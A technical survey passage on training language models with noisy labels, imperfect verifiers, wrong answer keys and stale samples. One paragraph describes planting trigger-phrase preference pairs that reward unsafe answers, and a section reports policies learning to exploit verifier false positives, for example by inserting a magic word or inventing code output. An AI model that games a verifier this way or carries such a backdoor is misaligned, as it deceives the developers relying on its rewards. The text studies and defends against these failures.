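Reliability estimates often penalise people who have knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a pharmacist correctly prefers an answer that warns of a rare drug interaction, while most annotators prefer a more reassuring one. The pharmacist's label will have a high loss, and reward models trained on popular preferences may also score the reassuring answer higher. Low model uncertainty makes the label look even less reliable.

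Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement and uncertainty could separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. The hard examples were 1,000 pairs with human scores no more than one point apart, and the mislabelled ones were 1,000 pairs whose scores they had altered with random noise. Disagreement averaged 0.34 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the mislabelled ones, while uncertainty averaged 0.23 and 0.14. The groups overlap, and if disagreement is normally distributed in each, a cut-off at 0.45 would misclassify about one in six examples from either group.

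The pharmacist's label is more difficult than the hard examples in this test because the model is confidently wrong about it rather than unsure. More labels from ordinary annotators would outvote the correct one. The developer needs another pharmacist's opinion, which is expensive but feasible if the developer asks for it only when a qualified annotator and the model strongly disagree.

Minority preferences also resemble errors. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer answer A and mistakes flip 20% of the labels. Of every 100 labels, 26 favour B, of which 18 are mistakes and eight are sincere. A method that discards all the labels for B therefore removes the minority view along with the errors.

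In human data, disagreement between annotators seems to be an especially poor sign of error. Yeh and colleagues examined groups in which their three annotators often disagreed, and attributed only 2% of the disagreements to mislabelling and about 94% to subjective questions, different priorities or different standards. For example, some annotators preferred an answer that gave advice immediately, while others preferred one that asked a follow-up question.

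Asking the same person again helps more than asking someone else. If errors are independent, someone who prefers B will choose it again 80% of the time, and someone who chose it by mistake will do so 20% of the time. In the example, a second vote for B raises the chance that the person prefers B from 31% to 64%, and a vote for A lowers it to 10%. A new annotator's vote gives information about how common each preference is, but not about whether the first annotator made a mistake. Luo and colleagues also note that partial reliability cannot be estimated for individual pairs without repeated annotations or further assumptions.

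### Wrong labels that look right

A model easily learns a consistent labelling mistake, so the mislabelled examples soon have a low loss. For example, a policy that has learned its annotators' bias towards long answers will classify the labels this bias made wrong as correct, and may flag correct labels that favour a short answer.

Luo and colleagues simulated errors of this type by making flips more likely when a feature unrelated to the true preference had a high value. They measured the angle between the learned and true preferences, where zero degrees is perfect and 90 means that the two are unrelated. When the features had a skewed distribution, the average angles were:

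| Labels flipped | DPO on correct labels | DPO on flipped labels | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 9° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 9° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 9° | 58° | 59° |

At 10%, estimating reliability removed a little over a quarter of the extra error that the flips caused. At 30% it removed almost none, and at 40% no method tested recovered the true direction. Luo and colleagues explain that their method uses the initial DPO fit to decide which labels are suspicious, so if systematic errors pull that fit towards a wrong rule, the method can stay near that rule.

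All the methods in this simulation used clean validation labels to choose their settings, but that did not solve the problem. Trusted labels could help more if experts used them to measure a separate error rate for each suspected pattern. For example, experts could check equal numbers of pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. A random sample might contain too few of the relevant pairs to show a difference in error rates.

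A judge with the same weakness as the annotators will also miss the errors that weakness causes. If both favour confident writing, the judge will confirm a label that favours a confident falsehood, and adding more judges with the same weakness does not help. If eight reward models each made independent errors on 20% of pairs, all eight would contradict a correct label fewer than three times in a million. But if they all make the same mistake about a subject, they may all contradict every correct label on it, and flipping those labels would replace correct feedback with errors.

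Yeh and colleagues chose eight models to reduce individual biases, but acknowledge that the models' judgements may still differ from true human preferences. Models trained on the same public datasets could have learned the same errors. An independent check needs different evidence, such as the result of running the code in an answer or a reliable source to compare a claim against. The developer should also check some labels that every model accepted, since these could include errors that all the models share.

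Deliberately planted labels can be even harder to find. Suppose someone adds 100 pairs to a dataset of 20,000, and each one rewards an unsafe answer when the prompt contains an unusual phrase. The phrase makes the pattern easy to learn, so the planted labels could soon have a low loss. They might not conflict with any other pair, and performance on a trusted set that doesn't contain the phrase would not reveal them. Experts who check 200 pairs at random have a 37% chance of seeing none of the planted ones.

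Records of where each label came from would help more than a larger random check. If all 100 pairs came from two accounts, experts could review a sample from each contributor and find the pattern quickly. The developer could also train a model without one contributor's labels and compare its answers with the full model's on prompts containing phrases unusually common in that contributor's data. An attacker who spreads the pairs across many accounts would make both checks less effective.

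## Learning from rewards that are sometimes wrong

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier replaces the annotator. Its errors can do more damage than an annotator's because the policy generates new answers throughout training and can learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier's error rate therefore matters less than whether its errors are random and whether the policy can learn to exploit them.

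### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Rule-based checkers are prone to false negatives, for instance because they don't recognise that two forms of a number are equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of maths training data in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models that act as judges are prone to false positives. Some accept 35% to 67% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

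A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, even if the checker works perfectly. If the key gives 12 for a problem whose answer is 15, the checker rejects every 15 and accepts every 12.

Let ρ₀ be the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and ρ₁ the false negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. If the errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀, so the difference is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁:

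| False positive rate | False negative rate | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

When the two rates add up to 1, the reward carries no information about correctness. Beyond that point it favours wrong answers.

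Below that point, random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction. An answer's average reward is ρ₀ plus (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) times its true reward. The constant ρ₀ has no effect on average, because the answers' probabilities sum to 1 and the policy cannot make every answer more likely. At error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the average gradient is 0.6 times the clean gradient.

Statisticians call the quantity 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how the share of wrong answers changes during training. In their model, the share shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell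 when J was negative.

They summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors slow the policy's learning but don't change where it ends up. The slowdown can still be large. Late in training, halving the remaining share of wrong answers increases the total number of steps by about 40% if there are no false negatives, but doubles it if there are any. If a developer stops runs with and without errors at the same step, the run with errors will produce a worse model.

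Moderate random noise seems to do little harm in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested combinations of error rates on code generation and recorded the highest average unit-test reward in each run. This was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. The measure is limited because it includes what the model could do before training. That probably accounts for most of the 0.781, since J was zero and the model had nothing to learn about correctness. Nearly every combination was also run only once.

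### What group normalisation changes

Most RLVR systems don't use the raw reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors change σ as well as J, so their effect depends on how hard the question is for the policy. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

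| Policy's answers that are right | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Share of gap that remains | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.8 | 39% | 27% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 61% | 88% |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 28% | 99% |

The factor of 0.6 is therefore accurate only for questions of medium difficulty. On a question the policy usually gets wrong, nearly three-quarters of the accepted answers are false positives.

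Normalisation also amplifies isolated errors. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1, it has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of them. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Over many groups, the effects largely cancel out if the errors are random, but not if they are systematic.

Discounting every reward by the same factor has almost no effect in ordinary GRPO, because GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the average by the standard deviation. Halving every reward, for example, halves both quantities and leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid division by zero.

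### Two corrections for known error rates

Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the rewards when the error rates are known. The backward correction recovers the true reward on average, much as robust DPO recovers the loss under the true label:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and about −0.17 for a rejected one. Right answers then earn 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. As with robust DPO, the correction adds noise, and it becomes unstable as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1.

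The forward correction requires only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by ρ₁ and that of a rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1. In this example, the multipliers are 0.3 and −0.7. The average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for wrong answers. The policy learns by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the right ones.

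Both corrections only rescale or shift the observed reward, so group normalisation cancels them. If three of a group's eight answers are accepted, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.29 whether the rewards for acceptance and rejection are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

They tested the forward correction on errors that a real rule-based checker made. A small language model re-examined a random tenth of the rejected answers in a process they call "appeals". The share of verdicts it overturned gave a running estimate of the false negative rate. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was:

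| Model | Before RLVR | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

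The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the plain checker's results. When the models had eight attempts at each problem, the correction helped two of them and made the other two slightly worse. The judge did badly as the only source of reward. Even when it was used to review the checker's decisions, it lowered the accuracy of three models, perhaps because it accepted too many wrong answers.

It is less clear that knowing the error rate produced the gains. The forward multiplier is the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ₁, and subtracting a constant changes individual updates but not the average gradient. For example, when the checker rejects every answer in a group, the group has no effect under GRPO, whereas the forward correction penalizes all of the answers. Some of the improvement could come from this change rather than from knowing the error rate. When Cai and colleagues supplied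 estimates of ρ₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 in a test where the true value was 0.2, performance hardly varied. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the estimate contributed little to the gains.

With random error rates of only 0.1 and 0.2, uncorrected training reduced the Llama model's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 60.7% to 50.0%, while either correction kept it near 61%. J was 0.7 in that experiment, so the theory predicts slower learning but no loss of knowledge. By Lambert's recommended test, a drop this large suggests a fault in the set-up. The corrections evidently avoided it, but they may look better against this baseline than they would against a stable one.

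### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their correction leaves a bias if errors also depend on the answer's style or content. The size of the bias depends on how strongly the verifier's errors correlate with features that the policy can make more or less common.

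Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such errors. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer to these, so they could track true accuracy alongside the reward from a faulty verifier.

Random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the verifier rejected right answers containing a common formatting mark, because the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Systematic false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers close enough to the true sum, the policy learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the answers in a group all earned the same reward and the policy had no differences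 in reward to learn from.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

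The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true answer could also cause a collapse where a two-sided verifier, which made more errors, caused only a plateau. This is probably because one-sided errors reward the policy for moving its answers away from the truth, while two-sided errors leave the truth in the middle of the accepted range.

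Real false positives may be harder to exploit than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks with incomplete test suites, which accepted the same wrong programs every time. Training did not make these false positives more common in any of three model families. They became slightly rarer in one family, and their share stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued for twice as long. One explanation is that a gap in one task's tests can be exploited only on that task, whereas a magic word earns a reward on every question. The theory for random errors predicts that the wrong programs should eventually disappear, but in two of the families they did not.

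### How robust is RLVR to wrong answer keys?

Several papers in 2025 reported that RLVR could tolerate very bad data. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If that were generally true, there would be little reason to discount poor feedback in RLVR.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that many of those incorrect answers were right. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a checker had marked them wrong because they differed from the key. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers, compared them with the answers marked wrong,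 and removed 16.4% of the dataset. They may have missed some correct answers, since eight of the 20 examples they first examined by hand were correct. If the true rate were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

They then trained the same Qwen model on the 12,769 problems that remained. Its accuracy was lower than after training on clean data, by 9% on MATH-500, 10% on the AIME competition problems and 8.5% on the AMC ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that any improvement came from learning the format. With several attempts per problem, it did worse than the untrained model.

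The model earned rewards 149% higher on the wrong answer keys than on the correct ones. The wrong keys were its own earlier mistakes, so it could reproduce them easily. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the run with the wrong keys was the better one.

Improved algorithms did not make up for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong, including one that used the forward correction with the true error rates. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

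The forward correction was very unlikely to work here because no single pair of error rates describes the individual questions. On half of them the answer key is right, so right answers earn 1 more than wrong ones. On the other half, the right answer always earns 0 and one particular wrong answer always earns 1. Averaged over the dataset, right answers still earn more than wrong ones, and a single pair of error rates would describe a weak but usable signal, even though the signal on each question is either perfect or reversed.

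Zhu and Kang also examined human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and had to correct 372. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. The forward correction did not consistently help, and on one model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

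Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for some models. They replaced some correct answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Results stayed close to those of clean training for most combinations of model and subject with up to 30% of the keys replaced. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with as many as 70% replaced. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on tasks about graphs (networks of points and connections), declined once 50% were replaced.

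The two studies are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Source of wrong keys | Models and tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own wrong answers, rechecked | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 1.5% below clean training at 10% wrong, 9.8% below at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes, 62% of examples | Five larger models, database queries | 5.7% to 12.1% below clean training |
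| Rahman and colleagues | Model's most frequent wrong answer | Qwen, maths and science | Gains survive up to 70% wrong |
| Rahman and colleagues | Model's most frequent wrong answer | Llama in maths and science, Qwen on graphs | Decline from 50% wrong |

For Qwen on maths, the source of the errors is similar and the results mostly agree, but the standards for success differ. Rahman and colleagues ask whether training still improves the model, while Zhu and Kang ask whether it does as well as clean training. A run that gains 25 points instead of 30 meets only the first standard. The results differ at low error rates, where Zhu and Kang report a measurable loss at 20% to 30% and Rahman and colleagues see little. Rahman and colleagues trained on 2,048 problems that the model could already solve at least once in 16 attempts, which may have made the correct keys easier to learn from. Some of their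 replacement answers might also be valid, as in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned. If 16% of them were, the 70% condition would contain 59% wrong keys.

Neither result conflicts with the experiments on random errors. A verifier whose errors vary randomly from one attempt to the next will still reward the right answer to every question some of the time, whereas a wrong answer key never rewards it.

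The difference between models may be the most useful finding for a developer. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to what a model learned before RLVR. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Its correct answers in maths also followed from its written reasoning less often than Qwen's did. To test this explanation, they gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. It could then learn with 70% of the answer keys wrong, which the instruction-tuned version without this extra training could not do. How much bad feedback a run can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model.

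### Wrong answers that the policy never gives

In supervised training, every wrong label affects the loss, but in RLVR a wrong answer key has no direct effect unless the policy writes the answer it contains. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the policy can produce its answer and inactive if it cannot.

Take the problem whose correct answer is 15. If the answer key is gibberish, the checker rejects everything the policy writes, all the advantages are zero, and the question is merely wasted. If the key is instead 12, and the policy answers 15 five times, 12 twice and 9 once, the two answers of 12 get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training pushes the policy away from the correct answer, which it gave most of the time.

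Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with each kind of wrong key. For active errors, they took a wrong answer from the policy's current output, so that it was always one the policy could give. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks and 27.7% on three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning. Afterwards it averaged:

| Wrong keys | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
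|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

With 90% inactive errors, the model had only 80 usable problems but still improved by more than 11 points in maths, whereas 90% active errors left it worse than when it started. At intermediate error rates, the two types of error lead to similar maths scores, and the damage from active errors is clearer on the other tests.

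Keys can be more or less active. If the policy gives a certain wrong answer 1% of the time, that answer appears in about 8% of groups of eight. Over ten passes through the data, it will appear at least once for more than half of such problems. Each time it is the only accepted answer in its group, it gets a large advantage of 2.65. An inactive key can also become active as the policy changes.

This may explain why random keys did so much harm in another of Zhu and Kang's experiments. They replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and training left accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. Most of these keys should have been inactive, but there were no correct keys, so nearly all the reward came from lucky matches. An answer that is the only match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9.

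Human mistakes in the BIRD database-query examples may not resemble the model's, so many of them could have been inactive. In that case, some of the drop in performance came from having 228 usable examples instead of 600. Training on those 228 alone would show how much of the drop came from having fewer usable examples and how much from misleading rewards.

Correct answer keys on some problems can partly make up for wrong ones on others. In a run with half the keys wrong, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose about as fast as on the rest, and only later fell behind. The same parameters handle both sets of problems, so a method learned from a problem with a correct key also helps on problems with wrong keys. Their remedy, online label refinement, uses this early progress to replace suspect keys with the policy's majority answers.

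When half the keys were wrong and active, selecting examples with a small loss, which can help with preference pairs, reduced average maths accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%, well below the untrained model. Yang and colleagues explain that in RLVR a small loss often means the policy's answers were all accepted or all rejected, so the policy could learn little from the selected questions.

### What a uniform discount can change

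A developer who distrusts the verifier might give all its rewards less weight. If the errors are random, the average update already points in the right direction, and a uniform discount at most lowers the effective learning rate. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

A uniform discount can't help with wrong answer keys, because it weakens feedback from the correct ones by the same proportion. Unequal weights can help, since a mislabelled question with zero weight no longer affects training. Correcting the key also removes the error, and it keeps the question usable. Both require finding the mislabelled questions first. For BIRD, that meant having one person correct each example and another check the correction.

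Discounting all rewards equally does not remove the incentive to exploit a false positive. If the verifier accepts every answer that contains "python", such an answer still earns as much as a correct one after all the rewards are halved. The developer has to distinguish the two kinds of answer, for example by adding a second verifier that does not share the weakness.

Favouring recent rewards could give more weight to wrong ones. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with approximate answers, the verifier's rules never changed, but the policy shifted towards answers that those rules misjudged, so the rewards from the first few steps were the most accurate.

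## Limiting the influence of samples from older versions of the model

Old samples can harm reinforcement learning even when every reward is correct. If an older version of the model often produced an answer that the current version would rarely produce, training on the older version's samples gives that answer too much influence. Developers still use old samples because waiting for new ones slows training.

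### Why training uses old answers

Many reinforcement-learning runs spend most of their time generating answers. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements showing that generation takes 70% to over 90% of each training step when the trainer waits for every answer. In their own runs, it took 49%, or 58% with longer answers. A few very long answers cause much of the delay, because processors that finish early sit idle until the last answer is done.

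Asynchronous training removes this wait. Some processors generate answers continuously while others update the policy with whatever answers are ready. The generating processors receive the new parameters only at intervals, so the policy may have changed ten times by the time an answer reaches the trainer. A processor can also receive new parameters partway through a long answer, in which case different versions of the policy generate different parts of it.

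Systems that wait for every answer also use slightly stale samples if they split each batch into several updates, since only the first update uses fresh data. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For all three algorithms tested, average accuracy after 1,600 updates was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4.

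### How the importance ratio corrects for old samples

The importance ratio is the probability of an answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Suppose an old version answered a question with "15" 20% of the time and "12" 80% of the time, while the current policy answers "15" 40% of the time and "12" 60% of the time. The ratio is 2 for "15" and 0.75 for "12". If 100 old answers contain 20 "15"s and 80 "12"s, weighting each answer by its ratio gives totals of 20 × 2 = 40 and 80 × 0.75 = 60, which match the average counts in 100 answers from the current policy.

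In training, the ratio multiplies each answer's contribution to the update:

update from one answer = ratio × advantage × gradient of log π(answer | question)

With exact ratios, the average update from old samples equals the average update from fresh ones. This holds only if the old version had some chance of writing every answer the current policy can write. If the old version never gave the answer 15, weighting its samples can't make up for the missing answer.

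### Why long answers make the ratio unstable

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the ratio of the current model's probability to the older model's is also a product. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000; if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. Small changes in each token's probability can therefore make an answer dominate a batch or have almost no influence on it.

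These examples assume that every token's probability moves in the same direction. In practice some rise and others fall, which makes the ratio less extreme but still unstable. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 78% of the batch for answers of 100 tokens, 8% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 2,000.

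A single extreme ratio can do similar damage. In a batch of 64 answers, if 63 have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, the effective sample size is 2.6. The correction would still be right on average over many batches, but the policy changes after each batch, so a bad update affects the answers in later batches.

### What each remedy gives up

Most remedies make extreme ratios less influential. This reduces the variance of the updates but introduces a bias, because the weighted answers no longer match the current policy's output on average. The methods treat the example of 1,000 tokens, each 1% more likely than before, very differently:

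| Method | Weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 21,000 | None |
| Truncation at 8 | 8 | Answers that have become much more likely count for too little |
| Masking above 8 | 0 | Such answers do not count at all |
| Average ratio for the whole answer | 1.01 | The weight hardly reflects how much more likely the answer has become |
| Separate ratio for each token | 1.01 per token | The weight ignores changes in how often the policy reaches that point in the answer |

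The average in the fourth row is a geometric mean, the thousandth root of the full ratio. The GSPO algorithm computes this average and clips it for the whole answer, so one unusual token has little effect on the result.

GRPO usually clips the ratio of each token to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely in an answer with a positive advantage, or 20% less likely in an answer with a negative one. This limits how far a batch can move the policy, but it also discards the tokens on which the old and new versions differ most.

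Capping staleness keeps the ratios closer to 1. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this. AReaL limits how far the writers can run ahead of the trainer. DORA allows only a fixed range of policy versions and moves on when the trainer has received every answer from the oldest. A tight cap can make the writers or the trainer wait, which reduces the speed gained from asynchronous training. If the system discards answers that exceed the cap, it tends to lose the longest ones, which often belong to the hardest problems.

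### Collapse at ten steps of staleness

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, using answers written by versions of the model up to ten updates old. They corrected for staleness with whole-answer ratios truncated at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The policy then moved sharply away from the version writing the answers, and both the training reward and the accuracy on new problems dropped. The same happened, in the same order, with a smaller model on school maths.

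Huang and colleagues tried only two thresholds, 2 and 8, and 8 worked better. With samples up to 12 updates old, truncating whole-answer ratios at 8 delayed collapse longer than truncating at 2, masking, or using token ratios or averages. Masking whole answers failed at both thresholds because it could remove nearly all of them. A larger threshold reduces bias but increases variance, so these results suggest that a threshold of 2 discarded too much. They do not show whether a threshold of 20 would work better than 8.

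Their proposed method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), keeps the truncation and adds two changes. It takes smaller steps when a few answers dominate the batch:

learning rate = normal rate × √(effective share of the batch now / effective share with fresh samples)

If the effective sample size falls from the whole batch to a quarter of it, the learning rate halves. This reduces the influence of the entire batch when its sample weights become unreliable, rather than discounting particular answers.

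VCPO also changes the baseline, the number that it subtracts from each reward. In place of GRPO's group average, it uses a weighted average:

baseline = Σ(ratio² × gradient size² × reward) / Σ(ratio² × gradient size²)

Answers with large ratios and large gradients cause most of the noise, so the baseline stays closest to their rewards. This baseline makes individual updates vary less and, like any constant baseline, leaves their average unchanged.

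Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with synchronous training, in which the trainer waits for fresh answers:

| Test | Maximum staleness with VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

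The claim that VCPO trains 2.5 times faster comes from the last row. VCPO needed 220 steps instead of 300, and each step was about 1.8 times faster. It also remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old, but allowing samples more than ten updates old did not speed up training further.

With truncation, permanently lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ made collapse less likely, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy did not prevent collapse either.

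### How much stale samples can still teach

Old samples could do harm because they lack useful information or because of how the algorithm uses them. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) separated these explanations in *Prosperity Before Collapse* by training on answers at least 256 updates old. GRPO with its usual clipping remained stable but performed worse than with fresh samples. When they removed the clipping, the policy at first learned much faster and sometimes matched training on fresh samples, but it eventually collapsed. The old answers must therefore have contained useful information that clipping had suppressed.

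Clipping does the most harm where the policy is uncertain about the next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. In 90 million training tokens, Zheng and colleagues found that tokens with ratios further from 1 had higher entropy on average. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included "thus" and "verify", which can begin a new step in the reasoning. *BAPO* (2025) also found that staler samples led GRPO to clip more tokens, while the policy's entropy fell faster and training became less stable.

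Zheng and colleagues' method, M2PO, replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the batch. It squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and removes the tokens with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. It considers only tokens that GRPO might clip. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio about 20% away from 1, similar to GRPO's limit, but individual ratios can be much further from 1 if most are closer. With a 32-billion-parameter model and old samples, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens, while M2PO removed 0.06%.

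Average accuracy on eight maths tests was:

| Model | GRPO, fresh samples | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Each figure comes from the point in the run with the best average on these same tests, so the table shows how good a model each method could produce, but not whether the model stayed that good as training continued. M2PO clips less than GRPO and could have improved training on fresh samples too, so its lead over GRPO trained on fresh samples doesn't show that old samples are better than new ones.

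Training on answers with negative advantages may be one cause of collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening GRPO's clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning on stale samples. It traced the later collapse to tokens in negative-advantage answers that the current policy had already become much less likely to write. Lowering their probabilities further teaches the policy little about what to write instead. A developer could discount these tokens and keep most of the old sample at full weight.

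### Why staleness and the learning rate act together

Ten small updates may change a policy less than one large update, so the number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, when the writers receive the latest parameters. They used GRPO without any additional correction for staleness. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters collapsed after the same numbers of updates:

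| Updates between synchronisations | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

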